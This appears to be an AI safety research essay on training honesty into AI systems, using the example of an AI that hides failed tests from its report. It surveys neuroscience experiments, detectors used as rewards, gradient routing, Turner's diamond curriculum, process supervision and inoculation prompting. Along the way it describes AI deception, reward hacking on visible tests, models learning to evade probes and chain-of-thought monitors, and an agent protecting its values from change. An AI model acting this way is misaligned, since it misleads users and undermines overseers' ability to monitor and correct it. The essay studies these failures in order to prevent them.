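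The dog experiment raises another problem. Suppose the system usually leaves three failed tests out of its reports, and today it leaves out one. A person who knows its record may rate the report well because it is an improvement. COACH could use that rating to move the system towards better behaviour, if the person's standards kept rising. But a thought assessor that treated the rating as a fixed label would learn that leaving out one failed test is honest.

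Value transport could reach back to the morning without a recording, if the system had kept the memory. When the label arrives, the system searches its memory for anything that helps predict what will happen next. Because the label concerns the report, the search may well find the moment of sending it. Suppose the label gives the situation a value of −1, α is 0.9, and the attention weights are 0.6 for sending the report and 0.1 for forming the plan. Sending then gets a penalty of 0.54, and the plan gets 0.09. Most of the penalty still goes to sending the report, but it now falls five minutes after the plan instead of six hours, a gap that ordinary learning might partly bridge over repeated cases.

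The search learns to recall whatever predicts the verdict. At the door, remembering the key was useful because the door wouldn't open without it. At 16:00, the best predictor may be that the report left out a failed test, whatever the reason. If people respond the same way to deliberate and accidental omissions, recalling the intention doesn't improve the prediction, so the system isn't trained to recall it. If people miss most of the lies, the most useful memory may be that the test records were easy to check.

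The memory may not contain the intention. Hung and colleagues trained their agent to store enough information to reconstruct what it saw, its last action and its last reward, and to predict future value. The intention isn't among these, although the internal state that the agent also stores might contain traces of it. A brain-like learner's concepts would also have changed since it stored the memory.

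Even if the search finds the plan, the transported penalty is still a single number for that moment, so the structural problem remains. Hung and colleagues' agent did learn to single out one part of a scene. After training, its predictions in the first room depended most on the part of the image that showed the key. But it had learned this from many attempts, some with the key and some without, and the feedback at the door was always correct. Synthetic returns would need similar experience. If they learned to recognise the false belief, they could penalise a new misleading plan as soon as the system thought of it, much as Byrnes wants a thought assessor to do. Like an assessor, they could also learn the wrong concept.

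None of these methods requires people to find a concept inside the agent. With value transport, people can inspect the attention weights to see which moments received the credit, as Hung and colleagues did for the coloured square. For the report, those weights could show that the penalty went to 10:00, but not which of the ideas active then had changed in value.

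## Rewarding an internal pattern when a detector sees it

Value transport can send a penalty back to 10:00, but it can't distinguish among the ideas active then. A detector might get both the time and the idea right. Detectors, which machine-learning researchers call probes and neuroscientists call decoders, are readouts trained to indicate whether a particular representation is active. If a detector responded to the idea that the user will believe something false, a program could deliver a penalty as soon as the system formed the plan. People would use their "dishonest" labels beforehand to train the detector.

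Byrnes's video scheme also turns a readout into a reward, but its assessors form inside the system. Researchers build a detector from outside and can test it before connecting it to anything.

### Dopamine for a pattern in motor cortex

According to Thorndike's law of effect, animals repeat actions that lead to reward. Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, tested whether the same holds for patterns of brain activity. They implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of mice and picked two arbitrary groups of two to four neurons. Every half second, a computer sorted each group's activity into one of four levels and subtracted the second group's level from the first's. The difference, from −3 to 3, set the pitch of a tone played to the mouse.

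The target was a difference of 3. To reach it, the first group had to be above the 90th percentile of its usual activity while the second was below its 10th. If the groups fired independently, this would happen by chance in about 1 per cent of half-second intervals. Each time the difference reached 3, light from an optical fibre stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons 1.5 seconds later. The opposite pattern, a difference of −3, was equally common at first but produced only a tone.

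The dopamine neurons responded to the light in ten mice but not in six control mice. Over four daily sessions, the ten mice came to produce the target more often than their normal activity would predict, while the controls didn't change. The researchers found no particular movement that the mice had learned, though they couldn't rule out very subtle ones.

Only five of the ten clearly preferred the target to its opposite in both of the last two sessions. The other five, as a group, produced the target more often but didn't come to prefer it, so some of the credit may have gone to something the two patterns shared. In the five good learners, the neurons connected to the decoder began to vary together, increasingly in the direction the decoder measured. Other recorded neurons did not change this way.

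The credit therefore reached a few neurons that were special only in being connected to the decoder. Unlike in taste aversion, no innate wiring could have singled them out. This is encouraging for a learner whose concepts have no fixed location. The tone may have helped, because it let the mouse hear how close it was and filled part of the delay before the dopamine.

Unusually, the decoder also couldn't be wrong about the target, because the researchers had defined the target as whatever produced a difference of 3. A deception detector, by contrast, could respond to something that isn't deception.

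### Credit spreads before it narrows

A reward can strengthen a target's neighbours even when the detector makes almost no mistakes. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) triggered stimulation with movements instead of brain activity. A wireless motion sensor recorded each mouse as it explored an open box, and an algorithm sorted its movements into about 35 actions. Whenever the mouse performed one chosen action, light stimulated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds. Fifteen mice received effective stimulation, and ten served as controls.

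After 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice performed the target action and similar actions more often, and very different actions less often. Over three daily training sessions, many of the similar actions became less common again, and the target became the main thing the mice did. The system gave dopamine for the wrong action only about once in 98,000 triggers, so detector errors don't explain why the similar actions increased.

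Tang and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlap, meaning that similar actions activate many of the same neurons in the striatum. The delta rule shows how overlap could produce both stages. Suppose the target action activates features 1 and 2, and a neighbouring action activates features 2 and 3. The target earns a reward of 1, the neighbour earns nothing, all weights start at zero, and α is 0.1. The table shows the predicted value of each action as the animal alternates between them.

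| Pairs of actions | Value of the target | Value of the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The neighbour at first gains value through the feature it shares with the target, but then loses that value because the animal keeps trying it and is never rewarded. Unrewarded neighbours therefore serve the same purpose as contrast clips in the video scheme. If the neighbour occurred only with the target, its value would never fall.

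Credit also spread backwards in time. Movements that occurred during stimulation, or usually came in the 1.2 seconds before it, became more frequent, but those that usually came afterwards didn't. In another experiment, mice received dopamine only after performing two particular actions in order, with any amount of other behaviour in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned to do this. Those that naturally left a long gap between the two actions learned more slowly, and they mastered the second action before the first. Their performance tended to improve suddenly once the typical gap fell below about two to four seconds.

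The mice could shorten the gap by performing the actions closer together. A system that misleads someone at 10:00 can't similarly bring forward the discovery at 16:00, but a detector that worked at 10:00 would make that unnecessary.

However, dopamine stimulation may not affect every kind of decision. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that stimulation made mice poke their noses into a port more often but didn't reproduce the effect of a natural reward on their choices in a two-step task. It proposes that rewards can change choices by giving an animal information about the hidden state of the task. A brain-like learner plans with a world-model, so a reward from a detector might make a pattern more frequent without changing the beliefs the learner uses to plan.

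### Decoded neurofeedback in people

In decoded neurofeedback, a program analyses a person's brain scans as they come in and pays the person for producing a target pattern. The person doesn't need to know what the pattern represents. *Computational methods in social neuroscience* explains that someone could learn to produce the pattern that normally accompanies seeing a spider without being aware of the connection.

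Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, used the method to change how people reacted to a coloured image. The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants looked at red and green striped patterns in a scanner. A decoder learned to distinguish the two colours from activity in early visual cortex, with an average accuracy of 72.1 per cent.
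2. The researchers paired both colours with electric shocks until participants showed a fear response to each. For each person, they chose one colour as the target and kept the other as a control.
3. On three consecutive days, participants looked at grey stripes and tried to enlarge a disc on a screen by any mental strategy they liked. The more their brain activity resembled the target colour's pattern, the larger the disc grew and the more money they earned.
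4. The next day, the researchers gave participants a few shocks to revive the fear and then showed them both colours.

Twenty-four people enrolled. Six showed no measurable fear response and one was too anxious to continue, so 17 went through the neurofeedback. On the first day, the decoder's estimated probability that the target colour was present averaged 50.2 per cent, about chance. It rose to 58.9 per cent on the second day and was 57.2 per cent on the third.

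At the start of the test, participants' skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear, increased less for the target colour than for the control (p = 0.018). The amygdala also responded less to the target (p = 0.042). This is fairly weak evidence from a small group, and the experimenter knew which colour was the target. But each person served as their own control, and the participants apparently didn't know what they had been paid for, since they guessed the target colour no better than chance.

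This is the closest human parallel to giving a chosen concept a new value. The researchers chose a representation in advance, rewarded it without showing people the thing it represents, and then found that they reacted differently to the real thing. But the representation was simple. Researchers know roughly where the brain processes colour and can show people as many examples of red as they need, but they can't do the same for the intention to deceive.

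The delay was also longer than in the mice. Each attempt lasted six seconds, and the disc appeared about seven seconds after the attempt ended, partly because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind brain activity. That is well beyond the two-second limit Yagishita and colleagues found in the mouse striatum. Something else must have connected the disc to the earlier brain activity, perhaps the participants' memory of what they had just tried.

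It is also uncertain whether the money mattered. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*, a systematic review, says the effect could come from counter-conditioning, in which a reward replaces an unpleasant outcome, or from exposure, in which the feared pattern returns without harm and the fear fades. If exposure explained the result, people would have improved just as much without a reward for the pattern.

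A later study, *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention*, applied the method to animals that people already feared. Training a decoder would normally have required showing participants those animals, so the researchers instead used hyperalignment, which uses recordings of other people's brains to predict how one person's brain represents something. The systematic review counts fear of this kind among the successes of decoded neurofeedback, but only in people who weren't patients. If something similar worked between artificial systems, it would help match one world-model to another, which is also a problem for Cannell's plan to transplant circuits.

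### Clinical trials of simpler neurofeedback

Clinical trials of a simpler method give reason for caution. This method trains people to control the average activity of a whole brain region instead of a decoded pattern. In *Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder*, a randomised, double-blind trial, 14 patients received feedback from their own amygdala and 11 received sham feedback. Thirty days later, the patients who received real feedback had improved more at controlling their amygdala. Symptoms improved in both groups, but not significantly more with real feedback.

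Other studies have had similar results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* includes studies in which patients' success at controlling an indirect measure of amygdala activity didn't correlate with their recovery. *Amygdala neurofeedback as an adjunct to residential dialectical behavior therapy* describes a pilot trial with patients in residential treatment for borderline personality disorder. The training engaged the amygdala but brought no consistent benefit beyond the usual treatment.

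These trials are weak evidence against decoded neurofeedback, since the amygdala's average activity reflects many things besides a particular fear, and a small trial can miss a real benefit. But they show that people can learn to change the number a program rewards without much change in the condition it was supposed to track. Likewise, a falling deception score in a brain-like learner could mean that the learner has become less deceptive or only that it has learned to lower the score.

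### Probes as rewards in language models

Researchers can read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, far more completely than they can read a brain. Experiments on language models are only an analogy for a brain-like learner, but they show how a detector performs when its output is used to reward a large system that has abstract concepts.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. A team at the company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with about 12 billion parameters, as follows:

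1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled each factual claim as supported or hallucinated.
2. Probes learned to predict these labels from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.
3. During training, whenever a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimated whether the response had fixed the problem. The reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and for staying on topic.

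The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction, 35 percentage points, came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 points came from the errors that these insertions fixed. Only 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31 per cent less. The reward therefore had a real but fairly small effect on what the model did unaided.

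The probes were useful partly because Gemma's activations contained information that it didn't reliably put into words. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 responses, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's written ratings. This supports the idea behind thought assessors, that a simple readout can use concepts a system has already learned. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response.

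But the monitoring probes were less accurate in use than in the initial tests. With the trained model, 85 per cent of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations, and they detected 56 per cent of all hallucinations. Of those detected, Gemma corrected 22 per cent and properly retracted 36 per cent, leaving 42 per cent unresolved.

Prasad and colleagues kept the reward probes on the frozen copy, which processed the trained model's responses. The trained model's learning therefore couldn't change the activations the probes used to compute the reward. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The researchers say more training could change this.

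A frozen copy of the system would be less useful for the misleading report. It can evaluate text because everything it needs is in the text, but the plan at 10:00 exists only in the activity of the system that forms it. A frozen copy reading the finished report might represent a sound product and nothing about deception, so the detector would have to read the learning system itself.

### Choosing where the system learns a concept

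Researchers could avoid searching for a concept if they decided in advance where the system would learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this in artificial neural networks by restricting which connections each training example could change. In the notation of the delta rule, the change in a weight becomes

Δwᵢ = αmᵢδxᵢ

where mᵢ is a mask, usually 0 or 1, that researchers set according to the example's label. This has the same form as the gate in taste aversion, but people choose it instead of evolution. In a deep network, the mask multiplies the error signal as backpropagation carries it backwards. The network still uses all its parts to compute its output.

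In one experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the error signal pass through only one of the many numbers that carry information between the model's middle layers. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had restricted the error signal only for "California". They could make the model write about California by increasing the number.

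Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". The labelled examples build useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help with related, unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for other regions to learn from. Byrnes's "finders keepers" property could attach an assessor to the wrong concept, but here it seems to help the researchers.

Absorption helps when labels are scarce. In another experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and directed learning from stories about forests and trees to a set of extra neurons, which they then deleted. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. However, the model performed somewhat worse on other stories.

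The experiment closest to the misleading report used an agent on a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but could check which square it reached in only some attempts. The agent could see when a square was being observed. In ordinary training, it lost a point for reaching an observed ghost and gained a point for reaching the diamond or an unobserved ghost. It learned to avoid observed ghosts and visit nearby unobserved ones.

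This is a very simple form of the problem of lying and getting caught. Cloud and colleagues avoided it by giving the agent two modules, one for the diamond and one for the ghost. When they could see which of the two the agent had reached, only the module for that object learned from the attempt. Unobserved attempts could train both. They then switched off the ghost module. With labels available for 5 per cent of the squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

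The results depend heavily on which examples and regions researchers choose, and the agent's world was tiny. Switching off a module also works only if what remains can still act sensibly. A person can probably be honest without a module for ghosts, but not without the concept of a false belief, which they need to notice that a sentence might mislead someone. For a brain-like learner, it would make more sense to keep the module and use it as a detector, which Cloud and colleagues suggest as another use for the method. Programmers would know where to look for the concept, provided they had labelled examples while the system was first learning it. Labels added even a few hours later would come too late to affect where the system stored it.

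### What the detector has to distinguish

A good detector for the misleading report would respond to the plan to make the user believe something false, and not to the other ideas active at 10:00. It would also have to ignore several other thoughts that contain the concept of a false belief:

- "Alice is deceiving Bob."
- "The user might find out what I left out."
- "This sentence could mislead the user, so I should rewrite it."

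If the detector responded to the first thought, it would make the system averse to noticing deception by others. If it responded mostly to the second, the system would learn not to think about getting caught. Penalising the third would be worst, because an honest system needs such thoughts to find its own mistakes. The concept of a false belief is active in all these thoughts and in the misleading plan. They differ in whose belief it is, who would cause it, and whether the system means to cause or prevent it.

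The detector would also need to be very accurate, because misleading plans are presumably rare. At ten thoughts a second, the learner has 216,000 thoughts between 10:00 and 16:00, and a plan that stays in mind for ten seconds is part of only 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would give 90 correct penalties and about 216 incorrect ones, so about 70 per cent of the penalties would be mistakes.

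Mistakes of this kind do limited harm if they fall at random, since each unrelated concept gets only a few penalties and later experience can offset them. The decoder in the fear study was wrong more than a quarter of the time in its initial tests, and people still seem to have learned from it. Mistakes that share a cause do much more harm. For example, if most of the 216 mistakes fell on thoughts about rewriting a misleading sentence, the system would learn to stop checking its sentences.

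The detector also has to stay accurate while the system learns. Athalye and colleagues recalibrated their decoder before every session, using that day's spontaneous activity. They needed no labels because they had defined the target by how active each group of neurons was relative to its usual level. Recalibrating a deception detector would require new, reliably labeled examples of the system planning to mislead someone. Training on a detector can make it less reliable, so its output can't show whether it still works. Researchers would need to check it against other evidence of what the system was thinking, ideally from situations where they already knew.

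## Arranging training episodes so that the intended thought is active

A deception detector has to find a pattern inside the system and keep finding it as the system learns. People might avoid this search by giving labels during structured episodes, which are training situations that bring the intended thought to mind and rule out competing explanations for the label.

### Turner's diamond curriculum

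In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner described a training programme of this kind, intended to produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values while still testing whether trainers can give an AI the value they intend. In his story the AI ends up killing everyone, which he accepts for the purposes of the exercise. He made up many of the details and expects some to be wrong.

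Turner relies on shard theory, which treats values as a collection of "shards". A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as an urge to eat pretzels that appears near a bag of them. The curriculum is meant to produce a strong shard for diamonds:

1. A large neural network learns to predict data that contains more about diamonds than usual. This gives it a world-model, which should include the concept of a diamond.
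2. The network learns to control a robot by imitating people. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond that it can see.
4. They replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the robot for approaching those.
5. They offer it gambles. Choosing two certain diamonds brings a penalty, and choosing a 50 per cent chance of five brings a reward.
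6. The tasks get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving difficult mazes. Every task ends near a diamond, with a reward.

Eventually the agent understands its own training. Turner argues that if it cares mainly about diamonds by then, it will protect that value, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

The fourth step serves the same purpose as the contrast clips in the video scheme. Turner gives examples of the objects, and the table adds invented features to show how they work together.

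| Object in front of the robot | Active features | Reward for approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond, gem, shiny, small, object | +1 |
| Sapphire | Gem, shiny, small, object | −1 |
| Five chairs | Object | −1 |
| White shiny object | Shiny, object | −1 |
| Small object | Small, object | −1 |

If the trainers used only the diamond, the delta rule would raise all five weights from 0 to 0.2. A sapphire would then score 0.8, and the robot would approach it. With all five kinds of episode, the only weights that fit are 2 for "diamond", −1 for "object" and 0 for the rest, so the robot approaches only diamonds.

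Turner mentions Charles Foster's suggestion to put a sign reading "diamond" under the diamond to make the concept more active. This could bring back the problem with the spoken words "human flourishing", unless the trainers sometimes put the sign under a sapphire.

The trainers don't need to know where the diamond concept is inside the robot. Turner thinks interpretability could help them check that only the diamond feature distinguishes the episodes, but most of the scheme relies on choosing the right objects. In the early episodes, the reward also arrives while the robot is looking at the diamond, so there is no delay. In the later tasks, the robot has to think of the diamond at the end of the maze while it is still finding its way there.

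### Why the diamond concept might get the credit

Turner argues that reward will keep strengthening the diamond concept because the concept guided the rewarded action. A very small network shows how this could happen. Let s be the robot's view of the diamond and x = us the activity of its diamond concept, where u is the connection through which the robot recognises diamonds. Let y = wx be how strongly that concept drives the robot to approach. When a reward produces an error δ, backpropagation changes u by αδws, where α is the learning rate. With the other terms equal, u therefore changes nine times as much when w is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

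So a concept that already guides decisions gets most of the further training. Once those decisions earn the full reward, little error remains to train a competing concept. Turner says this gives the diamond concept "job security" while the system keeps developing new concepts.

However, w changes by αδx, so reward can also give influence to a concept that was active but contributed nothing before. A commenter similarly argued that each training step strengthens every input that would have helped. The commenter also suspected that early lessons have less lasting influence in very large networks, since each step changes the network only slightly. Turner, whose plan depends heavily on early lessons, replied that effective learning algorithms may well have the properties he needs, especially if some humans have good values because of how they learn.

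In a brain-like learner, Byrnes's "finders keepers" property would help an early lesson last. But Byrnes expects the reward function to outweigh upbringing in the end, so the diamond shard would be secure only as long as the rewards kept reinforcing it.

Another reason Turner wants the object-swapping episodes to come early is that an agent that understood its training could approach diamonds just to earn reward, while really wanting shiny objects. He expects that an agent early in training can't do this, and that each reward will therefore change what it is inclined to do. The method is harder to apply to deception, because a system that can plan to mislead someone already understands a lot about what its trainers believe.

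### Objections to the curriculum

Wentworth, whose argument about natural abstractions supports part of the plan, thought most of the plan's pieces were right but that it had a fatal flaw. Human trainers make mistakes, so the agent may learn to predict their labels, including the wrong ones, instead of learning to value diamonds.

Turner replied that the agent already has a concept of a diamond at this stage but no concept of the labelling process. He imagined trainers watching between 50 and 1,000 attempts, and thought a few mistakes would only weaken the diamond shard. He asked what would go wrong, beyond the agent steering somewhat more strongly towards cut gems, if the trainers rewarded 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems and 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones.

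Wentworth answered that the agent only needs to pick up a simple pattern in the labelling errors, not understand the labelling process. His example was a simulated robot hand that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the ball. He also expected a shard that predicted the errors to gain influence exponentially. If ten mistaken labels each doubled its influence relative to the diamond shard, its relative influence would grow 1,024-fold. He later said that his argument didn't depend on the exact rate, and Turner questioned whether a rule for prediction applied to this kind of training.

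Quintin Pope, another shard theorist, expected the agent to acquire many shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because many imperfect shards could all make mistakes in the same situation.

Turner is probably right about scattered mistakes. For deception, though, Wentworth's objection is very strong, because the lies that people miss all went undiscovered.

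Wentworth's other complaint was that the curriculum rewards the robot for being near diamonds but never for creating them. The robot might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner agreed that trainers could add rewards for making diamonds, though he expected the robot to become interested in making them anyway. Rewarding the agent's own conduct could be an advantage when training honesty, because it might produce the first-person preference that Byrnes wants and that videos of Alice and Bob can't easily teach.

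Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the training could produce a capable agent that still cared about diamonds. He argued that the agent would never learn to think if its tasks stayed close to diamonds, and that rewards for tasks requiring thought would also promote other goals, such as understanding the world. In his replies under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner pointed to the chess games and mazes and accepted that other shards would form alongside the one for diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, but thought fairly simple changes to the training could fix that.

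Soares and Turner also disagreed about what would happen when the agent examined its own values. Soares thought the result would be very sensitive to how the agent resolved conflicts between them. Turner replied that an agent that mainly wanted diamonds would reject any new set of values that led to fewer diamonds. A commenter suspected that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as one for seeking power, would have the advantage. Honesty could then be at a disadvantage if the system had mostly followed it as a habit and rarely used it in planning.

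### Whether people get better at tracing their mistakes

In Turner's curriculum, trainers make credit easy to assign. People also seem to assign some credit themselves, and to get better at it as they mature. An older person may notice which of several past choices caused a bad result, and then behave differently without being punished again.

Shard theorists have found it puzzling that someone can change by thinking quietly about the past, if reward works by strengthening whatever led to it. A critic didn't find this puzzling, because older people have more experience, so coincidences average out and they eventually meet a situation in which the cause is obvious. The critic added that reinforcement also happens during reflection, because the brainstem is always evaluating thoughts.

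One shard theorist replied that the brainstem can respond to sugar on the tongue but cannot access what a private thought is about. The critic pointed to Byrnes's thought assessors, which do score thoughts. But an assessor for salivation responds the same way to any thought that predicts food, whether the person is reading a menu or remembering a meal. Another participant asked how anyone would set up such a circuit for deception. The critic conceded that deception might be too complicated and suggested looking for something simpler, such as cooperation with other agents.

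Both sides may be partly right. A richer world-model would help an adult bring back to mind the original reason for a choice. The assessors could then attach a value to that reason without the brainstem having to understand it. On this view, part of growing wiser is learning to recreate the thought that needs correcting. A trainer could similarly remind a system of its plan before giving the label.

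### Labelling each step of written reasoning

If a system wrote down its reasoning, people could label the step that went wrong. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which labels only the final result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using language models that solved mathematics problems.

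A model based on GPT-4 wrote each solution one line at a time. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly.

A reward model trained on the labels predicts the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution scores about 0.82 if each step has a probability of 0.98, but only about 0.08 if one of those probabilities falls to 0.10. A separate model learned from outcomes alone.

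The step-trained model chose correct solutions to 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote among the solutions.

These two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also compared smaller models that all learned from the same solutions. The large step-trained model supplied the labels in place of people. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every size of training set. But the researchers didn't use either kind of label to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment is evidence about judging reasoning, not about changing how a system reasons.

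The advantage may also be smaller in principle than it was in this test. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that both kinds of label led to similar final performance on easier mathematics. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover enough of the possible situations, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. But if it grew with the square of the number of steps, a task with 100 steps could still need 10,000 times as much data.

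The same paper shows that, where a program can check results or try out continuations, each step can be labeled with its advantage, which is how much it raises the expected result. COACH estimates the same quantity from human feedback. But any error in the final verdict carries over to these labels. If leaving out a failed test usually earns approval, the step where the system decides to leave it out has a positive advantage.

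For the misleading report, a written plan would let the person label the 10:00 line directly, but the label would still arrive at 16:00. A late label can still work for language models because training runs them over the old text again, which recreates much of the computation behind each step. A brain-like learner would have to reread its notes, and rereading them might not bring back the same thoughts.

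### Why some developers keep graders from reading the reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is part of its output. The model reads this reasoning while writing the rest, so it can influence the answer, but much of the computation behind each word is never written down. A model can therefore give a plausible reason for a conclusion it reached another way. Lightman and colleagues note that models trained on outcomes regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

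Rewarding good written reasoning can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it thinks. If a grader penalises the sentence "I will leave out the failed test so that the user trusts the product", the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by leaving the sentence out. Both earn the same reward from the grader, but leaving the sentence out lets the model keep whatever the plan gained. Using a probe's output as a reward carries the same danger, though text is probably easier to change than the activations a probe reads.

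This would destroy useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. The paper also raises the concern that changes in training could make this method unreliable.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI also recommends penalising models that exploit their test environments and checking the training data for opportunities to do so.

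Separation can fail in practice. OpenAI disclosed that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

A developer that follows the guideline can't use automated graders to reward each step of the model's reasoning. People can still read the reasoning to find out when a plan formed, but the reward has to depend on what the model does.

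### Changing the instructions around the same behaviour

Trainers can also change what a system learns from an example by changing the instructions that come with it. Two groups of researchers tested this on language models in October 2025 and called the method inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

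In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), working with researchers from Anthropic, applied the technique to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every example solution cheated by writing in the answer to that test. They then gave the model new problems and checked its solutions on the visible test and two hidden ones.

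With ordinary instructions, the model learned to cheat. Other copies learned from the same solutions, but their instructions asked for code that worked only on the visible test. When the researchers removed this request, those copies cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four wordings, they did better than the original model, even though every solution they learned from was a cheat. The researchers think the examples still taught the model to follow instructions and write valid code.

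Four unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use the language C#, worked much less well. The benefit therefore didn't come merely from using different instructions in training and testing.

The method also worked in three other tasks:

- A model rated restaurant reviews, and every training review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Telling the model to rate such reviews highly during training made it rely less on this coincidence later. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy that the model would otherwise have lost.
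- A small model learned mathematics from examples in which the user was always right. Telling it that the user was right made it less likely to agree with wrong answers afterwards. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".
- A model learned to write persuasive replies from toxic ones. Four of the five wordings that asked for hostile replies made its later replies less toxic than a safety instruction at test time did.

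*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, showed how selective the method can be. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time, but when the instruction accompanied the Spanish half, it reliably used French.

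Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code for users did not.

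The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In a simple version of this idea that uses the delta rule, one weight stands for a general tendency to cheat and another for the influence of the instruction. Their sum has to reach 1 to match the examples. Without an instruction, the general tendency rises from 0 to 1. If the instruction already contributes 0.8, the two weights split the remaining 0.2 equally, and the general tendency ends at 0.1. If the instruction contributes only 0.4 at the start, the general tendency ends at 0.3.

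This is the "finders keepers" effect again, used here to protect the model. It fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues, who measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. Stronger instructions generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, which used Qwen, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, yet some still protected the model. The results also don't support the delta rule's prediction that an unrelated instruction should take half the weight, so the rule captures only part of what happens.

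Both groups trained their models to copy examples, without using rewards. The results show that the same behaviour can generalise differently under different instructions. Equal rewards would plausibly also have different effects depending on the instructions, but Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

Inoculated models may also still show the behaviour under other conditions. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out the wider misalignment at test time, although they had not used it in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it.

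By analogy, a brain-like learner's reason for an action could affect what a label on that action teaches it. Suppose trainers tell a system to write a misleading report as an exercise and then reward the result. The system might learn to follow instructions rather than to mislead people. But if they label the report "dishonest", the label could discourage the system from obeying instructions. An episode meant to teach honesty should therefore let the system choose whether to mislead.

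### A structured episode for the misleading report

The following design combines these ideas for the label at 16:00. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a brain-like learner.

1. At 16:00 the person holds back the verdict and shows the system what it had in front of it that morning, including the user's question, the failed test and the unfinished draft.
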